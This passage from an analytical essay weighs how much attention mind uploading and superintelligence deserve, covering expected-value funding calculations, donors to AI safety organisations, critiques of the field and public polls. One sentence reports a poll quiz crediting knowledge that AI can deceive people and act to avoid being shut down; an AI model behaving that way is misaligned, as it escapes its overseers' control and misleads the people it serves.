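In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build almost any object by positioning reactive molecules one at a time. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, replied that the machine's "fingers" would be too fat to work in so small a space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins with molecular machinery. Forty years after the book,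 nobody has made a general-purpose assembler. People who planned on not having assemblers have been right so far, though no experiment has shown that assemblers are impossible.

Cold fusion is a clearer example of a proposal that failed. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature by running an electric current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. The claim promised almost limitless energy if true, and it was cheap to test, so laboratories around the world set aside other work to try it. Most found nothing, and by the end of the year a panel advising the US Department of Energy had concluded that the evidence was not persuasive.

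It was reasonable for those laboratories to investigate cold fusion in March, and for most of them to stop when they did. By December, success would have been as valuable as in the spring, but it was far less likely. Google later spent roughly $10 million to have about 30 researchers look again. In 2019 they reported no sign of cold fusion, along with modest improvements to instruments and methods for studying metals loaded with hydrogen. A second look was defensible at that price, given these by-products and the potential value of success.

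These cases differ in how the experts reached their verdicts. With cold fusion, they ran the experiment. Smalley argued against a mechanism that Drexler said was not the one he had proposed. Rutherford had a sound argument about one method and wrongly applied it to all the others. Paul Allen made the same mistake about AI when he assumed that programmers would have to understand human thought before they could match it. A critic of uploading who says that electron microscopes can't see enough may be right, but uploading could still work by another method.

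The record of wrong dismissals is the weakest of the four arguments. It is a reason to read a dismissal closely to see what it covers, but it cannot make any particular idea more probable, because people with unsound ideas can also cite Rutherford's mistaken dismissal of atomic power.

### Preparation takes time

The fourth argument is that laws, safety methods and professional habits take years to develop, so a technology may arrive before they are ready. If early work would remain useful, it makes sense to start while the technology is still unlikely.

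Szilard's history supports this better than the moonshine story does. He applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, four years before anyone discovered fission. Much of it was wrong. It relied partly on a reaction in beryllium that doesn't release energy, and on heavier relatives of the neutron that nobody had shown to exist. An expert who read it at the time could fairly have put it aside. But Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for years when fission was discovered, and he saw at once what it could mean.

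Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues make a similar case for studying emulation. They mention life extension and the possibility that someone could extract private memories from a preserved brain without permission. They want people to understand such problems in the decades before the technology might exist.

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thinks this kind of reasoning is often illegitimate. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes arguments that begin with a mere possibility and end with a demand for action, such as the argument that if brain implants could read thoughts, we must now protect the privacy of thoughts. By the end of the argument, the possibility has become something like a prediction. His starkest example is the claim that, if science could abolish ageing, anybody who questions the research is complicit in murder.

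Nordmann also objects that ethical concern is a scarce resource that people shouldn't waste on "incredible futures". *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about his argument, calls this a matter of opportunity cost. If an ethicist spends the year on one of Nordmann's examples, a world where molecular machines make goods for free, they can't spend it studying whether the nanoparticles in existing products are toxic.

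Nordmann thinks people should proceed as they did with climate change. Before arguing about how to live in a warmer world, governments and the public satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real or at least highly plausible. They did not assume any new scientific breakthrough. Nordmann also accuses futurists of confusing what the laws of nature allow with what people can build.

Nordmann mocked a forecast about how fast paralysed patients would communicate through brain implants. Notes from a workshop had observed that patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and that at this rate they might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The forecast was too early, and Nordmann was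 right that decoding attempted speech isn't reading thoughts. But ethicists who had started work on the subject in 2007 would not have wasted their time.

The other example was human-level AI. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictured 2050 without it was making a big assumption that could well prove false. Nordmann replied that lack of certainty doesn't make something likely, and compared this reasoning to creationists' demands that biologists prove evolution absolutely. His logical point is correct, but AI researchers now give even odds that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, so many experts now expect the future he called incredible.

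The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, science would advance without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She thought the concern about speculation was a distraction, and that people should put their effort where it will protect or create the most value. In her view, a sufficiently terrible outcome can justify preparation even when it is very unlikely.

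Roache has the better principle, but Nordmann has noticed how people misapply it. The principle requires an honest estimate of probability, and he describes people starting with a small probability and then, halfway through the argument, replacing it with a large one without saying so. They can avoid this by writing the estimate down and using the same number throughout.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder is considering a programme to study the consequences of human emulation, including questions of consent, privacy and the legal status of copies. Employing 20 people for 20 years at $250,000 each a year would cost $100 million.

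Assume that if emulation arrived by 2075 and society handled it badly, the harm would be worth $1 trillion, a little under 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year. Assume also that the programme has a 1 per cent chance of preventing that harm. Both figures are invented, and the second is the sort that advocates tend to leave out. Together they make the programme worth $10 billion if emulation arrives, and nothing if it doesn't. The expected benefit is then

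probability of emulation × 1% × $1 trillion

| Chance of human emulation by 2075 | Expected benefit | Benefit for each dollar spent | Chance of preventing the harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the neuroscientists' median) | $1 billion | $10 | 0.1% |
| 1% | $100 million | $1 | 1% |
| 0.01% | $1 million | 1 cent | 100% |

The programme breaks even if the chance of emulation is 1 per cent. At the neuroscientists' figure, it looks well worth its cost. At 0.01 per cent, it would recover its cost only if it were certain to prevent the harm. An advocate could still justify it by raising the estimate of the harm to $100 trillion, but this is the reasoning in Pascal's mugging, where a mugger makes an improbable claim seem worth acting on by raising the stakes.

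Breaking even is also too low a standard. If the funder could get $5 of benefit for each dollar spent elsewhere, emulation would need a probability of 5 per cent to compete, which puts a number on Nordmann's point about scarce resources. If the funder instead discounts benefits by 3 per cent a year over 50 years, they shrink to less than a quarter of their value, and the original break-even probability rises from 1 per cent to about 4.4 per cent. Both adjustments together raise the required probability to about 22 per cent, and the programme fails this test even at the neuroscientists' figure.

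However, the funder doesn't have to decide everything now. The same neuroscientists expect a worm emulation around 2045, and a 20-year programme could start then and still finish before 2075. The funder would know before starting it whether the worm emulation had worked, which should greatly raise or lower the probability of a human emulation. Until then, two or three people could continue research on the subject for under $1 million a year.

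### How much attention each proposal can claim

For uploading, the strongest of these arguments is the one from by-products, which best supports research on small animals. It can justify funding complete recordings and maps of worms, flies and fish, probably on a larger scale than today, because the results would be useful even if emulation failed. The argument from preparation justifies funding a few lawyers and philosophers. The stakes may be high for anyone who hopes to survive death, but they don't yet justify a crash programme to emulate a person, because nobody knows what such a programme should measure. Some people who worry about AI oppose emulation research altogether, because it might give AI developers powerful techniques copied from the brain long before it produced a faithful copy of anyone.

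Superintelligence justifies much more research. The LEAP experts' estimate of a 2 per cent chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 is a reasonable starting point, although it covers any kind of AI. A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, so the expected loss is at least 16 million lives. A research programme that cost $1 billion and removed one-thousandth of the risk would save about 16,000 lives in expectation. Even at $1 million a life, far less than American regulators use, that is worth $16 billion.

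Even the sceptical superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 implies an expected loss of 31 million lives. The case for funding the research is therefore much the same whether the risk is 0.4 per cent or 5 per cent.

The assumption that the programme removes one-thousandth of the risk matters far more. If it removed only a millionth, it would save 16 lives in expectation and be a terrible use of $1 billion. To break even, it must remove about one part in 16,000. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk, and the first billion dollars probably does more than the tenth, for the same reason that Kitcher's seventy-fourth chemist added so little. The figures support a substantial research field and regular attention from governments. They don't settle whether to halt development, because a halt would cost much more and needs its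 own calculation.

A funder can wait until a worm has been emulated before spending heavily on human emulation, but there may be less time to wait on superintelligence. If the AI researchers' estimate of 2047 is about right, a 20-year programme on superintelligence that starts in 2026 would finish only one year before then.

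## Funding, reputation and organised advocacy

A research subject can grow for reasons unrelated to the quality of the arguments for it, such as a supporter suddenly becoming rich or a famous scientist making an embarrassing topic respectable. Both have happened with superintelligence. Uploading has attracted far less money of its own and relies on brain maps that governments and charities fund for other purposes.

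### A few rich donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then came to fear that a superintelligence would be dangerous, and from about 2005 the institute worked mainly on that danger. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives a total of 4,813 donors over the institute's history, but MIRI has depended heavily on a few of them. Its *Transparency and Financials* names or describes the 12 largest, five of whom are cryptocurrency investors or developers. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it launched Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and funded it for three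 years.

These are the main organisations that have studied or promoted the two proposals:

| Organisation | Founded | Main documented funding |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, now MIRI | 2000 | $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, $5.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, $1.6 million each from Jaan Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 (closed 2024) | Part of James Martin's gift, then over $20 million from Open Philanthropy by 2022 |
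| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | $10 million from Elon Musk, about $500 million from Buterin |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 2014 | Mostly Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
| Brain Preservation Foundation | 2010 | $100,000 for its prize |
| Carboncopies Foundation | 2010 | Run largely by volunteers |

The Oxford figure comes from EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. In 2021 Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a large holding of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group* reports that he expected the institute to get only $10 million to $25 million for it, because there were so few buyers. A speculative craze raised the gift to $500 million, at least 20 times what he expected,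 although the case for worrying about superintelligence had not changed.

Buterin now objects that the Future of Life Institute has moved from technical work into political and cultural campaigning. The institute's *Finances* calls his gift unconditional and says it helps guarantee the institute's independence. The institute takes no donations from big technology companies.

The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, including money for malaria vaccines and farm animals. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its spending on AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and is expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. A $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new organisation for research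 on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

That grant was 1,600 times the size of the brain preservation prize. In its *Prize Overview*, the Brain Preservation Foundation promises to list every donation of $1,000 or more, a threshold that suits a small charity. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* was funded by an investment firm, the Foresight Institute and a company that bears Maximilian Schons's name.

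### Promises that are hard to drop

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about the future affect what scientists do now. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two of its founders, described a common sequence. Researchers promise that a technology will do something important. Funders who believe them provide money, and the promise becomes a commitment to deliver. Other people then hire staff or start rival programmes because they assume the technology is coming. Giving up would then eliminate jobs and damage reputations, so people have reasons to defend the promise that don't depend on the evidence.

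Expecting something can also help make it happen. Chip makers met the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years partly because each company assumed its competitors would meet it and planned accordingly.

Many of the early claims about superintelligence were warnings, but they also helped to attract money to the field. From 2006 Yudkowsky's institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference that the venture capitalist Peter Thiel helped to start and fund. The founders of DeepMind met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became one of their first investors. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. By then, Yudkowsky wanted all such work to stop.

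The same donors often funded both warnings about advanced AI and the labs building it. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, the same year his $10 million donation started the Future of Life Institute's grants. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tallinn, a Skype developer and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. These donors hoped that careful people would build advanced AI before careless ones did, but each new lab also gave the others a reason to hurry.

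Companies now name superintelligence as their goal. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within three months, without a product. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. A company that gave up the goal would have to explain its decision to investors who funded it and researchers who joined because of it.

Funding for safety research may also come to depend on the success of AI companies. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy. He says he gave up his doubts about rapid AI progress after half expecting a slowdown for several years and not seeing one. In a footnote, he admits that this is "exactly the sort of extrapolative expectations dynamic that can drive bubbles".

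AI has been through such a bubble before. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future". Around 1973 the American military's research agency cut its spending on AI, and the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. For decades afterwards, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility.

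The backlash was partly a response to promises nobody had made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate how extreme some other early forecasts were.

So expectations can lead people to give an idea too little attention as well as too much. They are also a poor guide to which proposals will work. The Human Brain Project won its funding by promising to simulate a human brain, and it did not do so. AI companies made promises at least as large, and their systems now prove famous theorems. Enthusiasm helped fund the chips for those systems, but whether a proof is correct does not depend on it.

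### Hayworth as a visioneer

The historian McCray introduced the word "visioneer", from "visionary" and "engineer", in his 2013 book *The Visioneers*. A visioneer imagines a radically different future, does technical work towards it and promotes it to the public. McCray's main examples are Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed space colonies, and Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular assemblers.

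As a graduate student, Kenneth Hayworth built a machine in his garage that changed how researchers cut brain tissue for electron microscopes. The machine helped him win a grant from a respected neuroscience fund and a fellowship at Harvard. Fight Aging!'s *A Profile of Kenneth Hayworth, Brain Preservation Prize Founder* (2012) quotes his prediction that by 2110 uploading would be as common as laser eye surgery, and mentions that he wanted to have his own brain preserved in plastic.

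Hayworth's machine was useful to people who had no interest in living for ever, so visioneers can be good for science even when their visions fail. He has also become more cautious, as his criticism of Eon's fruit fly showed. The sociology of expectations would predict pressure on him to keep making bold promises, but people can resist it.

The closest equivalent for superintelligence is Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who described the goal to investors and then led the engineering. Bostrom and Yudkowsky contributed the vision and much of the publicity, but not the engineering.

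### Eugenics and general AI

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement they criticise, published the most hostile account of where these ideas come from. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Members of these movements hope to use technology to improve or replace human beings, or put great weight on the far future.

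In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics remain widespread among people who build AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them avoid accountability.

The social connections are real, since Bostrom and Anders Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians. According to Ough, Torres found a 1996 message to the group's mailing list in which Bostrom called black people less intelligent than white people. Bostrom published it with an apology in January 2023, before Torres could. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist.

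But the history of the Extropians doesn't explain why everyone who takes superintelligence seriously does so. Turing and Good discussed machines surpassing human intelligence long before the group existed, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because of what language models could do. People within the seven movements also disagree about whether to build AGI at all. Torres replies that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have visions of the future that are "more or less identical".

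Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose because they know what it is supposed to do. In their abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. That would be a strong reason not to build one, a position close to the prohibition that Hinton, Bengio and Russell demanded in 2025.

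### A community that produces its own evidence

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues examine how concern about AI spreads. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and study its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a campus reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a technology company and keeps reading the community's forums in the evenings.

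Berger's letter describes a first grant of $250,000 that his organisation made in 2019 to a summer programme some students were running as a side project. The programme, now called MATS, has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to around 100 at a time, and reports that over 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security. Berger presents the grant as one of his best investments. Ahmed would probably see the same figures as evidence for her account, and both interpretations could be right.

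A summary of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* puts her view more sharply, describing a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". This matters to anyone who relies on surveys and forecasts. Coefficient Giving recently awarded $68 million over three years to the research group Epoch AI, and the project that became AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, started at the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute's warnings, the survey and the funder's alarm partly reflect the same people's judgement, so they are not three independent signs of danger.

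These groups also publish results that weaken the case for alarm, such as Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method. Funders may have more influence over which questions researchers ask than over what they find. Each study may be honest, but a donor who worries about extinction will still pay for many studies of extinction.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a related concern that these researchers avoided academia's burdens by building their own intellectual world outside universities, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Peer review is slow, but it forces researchers to answer people who don't already agree with them.

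### Heaven, hell and publicity

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the books of Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that both kinds of writing describe the present world as limited and painful and predict a great change, after which people will live for ever in better bodies. He also argued that such promises raise the prestige of robotics and help it attract money.

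The comparison suits uploading especially well, since Moravec offered an escape from the body and from death. It helps to explain why people want uploading to be possible, and it is a good reason to check their estimates, but it is not evidence about whether a microscope can measure a synapse. Technology can eventually fulfil an old wish, as the aeroplane did after people had told stories about flying for thousands of years.

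In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, complained about "criti-hype", criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology but predicts disaster where the company promises benefits. Such criticism still advertises the company, and it brings the critic an audience. *Nature*'s editors made a similar complaint about AI in 2023.

Critics can avoid spreading exaggerated claims by checking them first, as the neuroscientists who objected to Eon's claim of an uploaded fruit fly did. Somebody who had immediately campaigned for the rights of uploaded flies would have helped Eon spread that claim. With superintelligence, Vinsel's charge depends on whether the warnings exaggerate what machines can do. It was reasonable to suspect exaggeration in 2021, but critics who feared very capable mathematical machines would have been right by 2026.

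### Interests on both sides

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy, since a vain person who wants funding can still be right. But the source matters when a claim rests on someone's word. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company may be right about its new drug, but a sensible patient would still want to see the trial results. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is a personal judgement, so it is fair to ask what might have influenced him.

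Some people have made considerable personal sacrifices to warn about AI. Hinton gave up his post at Google. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares. MIRI's list of donors includes its president, Nate Soares, who gave $33,230, and Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, who gave $33,104.

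Such sacrifices are good evidence that people are sincere but weak evidence that they are right, since people have also given away their savings because they expected the world to end on a particular date. The sacrifices do make it hard to argue that the warnings are just marketing. Financial incentives also mostly discourage such warnings. Berger says that some of the people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at large AI companies, and employees with shares in those companies lose money if governments halt development.

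### What it cost to go first

In 1976 the AI scientist Drew McDermott wrote, in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, that his field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". Work on general intelligence kept that reputation longer than other AI research. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that talking about it in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe", and that people at conferences were still rolling their eyes in 2010. Such recollections come from people who succeeded. Researchers who dropped the subject to get a job are harder to find, and nobody has counted them.

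Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute had temporary contracts and worked for years in an ugly office. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and the institute closed in April 2024.

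The Future of Humanity Institute's closure seems to have had more to do with its relations with Oxford than with the reputation of its subject. In his final report, quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, Sandberg described "a gradual suffocation" by the faculty. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group that studied similar questions in the same faculty, outlived it. By then the subject no longer needed Oxford's support. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote in its closing statement that AI laboratories and government agencies had taken up topics that once barely survived "at the margins of a single philosophy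 department".

Supporters of uploading tried to gain respectability through the brain preservation prize, which Hayworth's foundation announced in 2010, as Preserving Hope recounts in *The Brain Preservation Foundation*. The prize lets sceptics judge the preserved tissue without having to judge the people who preserved it. After a team won the small-mammal category with a rabbit brain, Hayworth said, "This is not your father's cryonics". The Brain Preservation Foundation said in *Newly invented Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation procedure wins Brain Preservation Prize* that it hoped the result would start a debate among mainstream scientists.

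The method had some mainstream support until MIT broke with Nectome. Andrew McKenzie and his colleagues have since written about "structural brain preservation" instead of cryonics, partly because he expected mainstream researchers to find the term more agreeable. Schons says that emulation has long felt like a science-fiction topic, and Davy Deng still gets suspicious looks when he mentions it in Boston.

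Senior scientists who came to take superintelligence seriously have done more for the subject's reputation than any prize. A young researcher who worries about it can now cite Hinton and Bengio, and can also find a job. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute once counted 308 emails needed to get a single small grant into their account. In 2026, 12 days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

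## Public and political opinion

A few donors can fund a research field, but a ban on superintelligence would need support from voters, and a company that uploaded people would need customers. Pollsters have asked the public many questions about AI but very few about uploading. The best evidence of what people think about uploading comes from researchers who gave them a short story and asked their opinion of the man in it.

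### A scientist wakes up in a computer

The man is a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's functions onto a computer. When they have finished, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. The plot comes from an operation that Moravec imagined.

Michael Laakasuo, a cognitive scientist at the University of Helsinki, has led most of this research. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 268 Americans recruited online, 381 visitors to a Finnish public library and 303 Finnish students. Participants read a version of the story and rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" from 1 to 7.

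People who cared more about purity condemned the scientist more in all four studies. The questionnaire measured concern for purity with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, such as overhearing strangers having sex, also condemned him more, but disgust at germs made no difference. Few readers found the story itself disgusting, and their average rating was below 3 out of 7.

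Science fiction fans were more likely to approve of mind uploading. In the Finnish studies, each extra point on a seven-point scale of interest in science fiction went with 0.2 to 0.3 of a point more approval. The most devoted fans would score about 1.3 to 1.7 points higher than people with no interest at all. Laakasuo and his colleagues think books and films make the idea familiar, but people who already like the idea may also seek them out.

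Changing the details of the story had no measurable effect, whether the scientist ended up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and whether his heart stopped or kept beating. But only about 40 people read each version in the first of these experiments, so that experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Laakasuo and his colleagues may have reported one finding backwards. They say that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, which suggested that readers didn't see the operation as a kind of suicide. But higher scores on their suicide scale, as they describe it, mean greater approval of suicide, and higher scores went with approval of uploading. The link also disappeared once they allowed for other moral attitudes. People anxious about death were also more approving of uploading, though this effect faded when the analysis included sexual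 disgust.

The group later tested 1,007 English-speaking adults. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, approved more of mind uploading, but they found no such link with psychopathy. They took this as support for the worry that antisocial people would be especially likely to adopt uploading. However, the participants were judging a fictional stranger who uploaded his mind, and approving of his choice isn't the same as wanting to upload their own.

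*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) compared the same people's approval of mind uploading according to their beliefs about death. Average approval was 4.6 among those who thought nothing survives death, 4.2 among the unsure and 3.9 among believers in an afterlife. All three averages are close to the midpoint of 4, so even the most favourable group was lukewarm. About two-thirds of the sample were atheists or agnostics, and a more religious sample would probably have approved less.

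Nobody has a good explanation for the role of sexual disgust. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo said that his group had repeated the result many times but "cannot make heads or tails" of it.

### Would people want it for themselves?

For *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024), Thornton, Lang and colleagues asked 128 people whether they would upload if their body were dying, and 38 per cent said they would. Beforehand, the participants had spent an average of 71 minutes on a website about two uploaded characters, with clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. In an online survey of 82 people in 2020, just over a quarter said yes and almost twice as many said no.

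Thornton and her colleagues conclude that uploading has become more popular. The figures can't establish that, because the 2020 group had not seen the stories and samples this small can differ by 12 points by chance. The participants' reasons are more informative. They were most attracted by being there for loved ones after death, and most afraid of mental abuse or torture. Given a choice between living for ever and a fixed extension of life, 41 per cent preferred the extension. About a quarter, including one who saw "a charm in becoming compost", wanted neither.

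Rich people may be keener on mind uploading. Futurism's *Why are we not surprised?* reports a survey in which 41 per cent of the wealthiest Americans said they would download their consciousness into a computer to live for ever, compared with 19 per cent of those on lower incomes. A venture capital firm helped to conduct the survey, and Futurism gives neither the sample size nor the exact wording of the question.

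There appears to be no good national poll on whether people expect or want uploading. The nearest polls are British and concern other ways of escaping death. *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) reports a 2021 YouGov survey of 5,153 adults. In that survey, 19 per cent agreed with the statement "I would like to live forever if scientists were able to engineer it", and 60 per cent disagreed. 13 per cent wanted to be "cryogenically frozen after my death so I can be revived centuries later". People who definitely believed in life after death were as likely to want this as people who definitely did not, so Laakasuo's finding about afterlife beliefs and uploading may not extend to what people want for themselves.

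YouGov's *One in eight Britons are willing to be cryogenically frozen* gives the same figure, 13 per cent, for 2018, when the question left cost aside. Among people who thought somebody already frozen would one day be revived, 48 per cent were willing to be frozen. Some people therefore refuse because they doubt that cryonics works. But most people also said no to living for ever, although that question assumed that scientists could make it possible.

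Americans are also wary of much smaller changes to the brain. Pew Research Center found that 78 per cent of US adults would not want a computer chip in their brain to help them process information.

### Two-thirds against superintelligence?

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description given to respondents, which defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and they rated lists of benefits and risks, including human extinction.

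Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that when respondents were then asked whether and how such AI should be developed, 30 per cent said never, and another 34 per cent said only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16 per cent accepted normal business development or wanted it as quickly as possible.

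The description mentioned both sides, but part of it could have alarmed people. They read that many AI researchers believed superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. But the typical AI researcher surveyed in 2023 thought such a jump unlikely even within two years.

Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result of his own poll. Only 5 per cent of respondents wanted development as quickly as possible, but the other 95 per cent included people who would leave it to ordinary business and people who were unsure.

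The institute also reports that people who know more about AI worry more. Among those who scored highest on its quiz about what AI can do, 79 per cent considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of the lowest scorers. However, the quiz partly measured exposure to warnings about AI, because it gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down.

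Another survey, with a different sponsor and different wording, supports the main result. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that 63 per cent of a nationally representative American sample supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023. It is therefore reasonable to believe that most Americans who are asked about superintelligence oppose building it under present conditions. It is harder to tell how strongly they feel, because a person can support a ban in a questionnaire and never think of it when voting.

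### When the public expects it

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 per cent of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* (2024) similarly found that Americans expected superintelligence within two to five years. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expect even AGI, which is less advanced than superintelligence, to arrive much later.

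The panel's public members also seem to doubt the early dates. When asked about measurable outcomes, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI, they have generally expected slower progress than the panel's experts. People may say superintelligence is three years away without expecting their own office to change much by then.

Respondents may also have a weak definition of "intelligent" in mind. YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2024) asked 1,113 Americans, "By when, if ever, would you expect computers to become more intelligent than people?" The most common answer, given by 30 per cent, was that computers already were, while 15 per cent said never.

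Small differences in wording matter just as much when pollsters ask about danger. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), for example, asked about the use of AI in science and technology and didn't mention superintelligence in the questions below.

| Date | What Americans were asked about | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Concern about "computers that are more intelligent than people attacking humanity" | 48% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
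| March 2025 | Concern that AI could cause the end of the human race | 37% concerned | YouGov, cited by Future of Life Institute |
| September–October 2025 | The chance that advanced AI will cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards | Two-thirds put it at 61% or more | Future of Life Institute |
| Published July 2026 | Whether AI in science and technology will "have unintended outcomes that are harmful" | 69.5% agreed | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
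| Published July 2026 | Whether it will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed" | 59.4% agreed | University of Wisconsin–Madison |

The worries in the middle column (an attack by computers, the end of the human race and an unintended harmful outcome) are very different, so the figures do not show that concern fell in 2025 and then almost doubled. In the Wisconsin poll, more people agreed that AI would make life better for the average person (45.4 per cent) than worse (34.9 per cent).

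Opinion has changed more clearly on jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 per cent of Americans thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. But people can expect AI to take jobs without expecting superintelligence.

### An evening at Harvard

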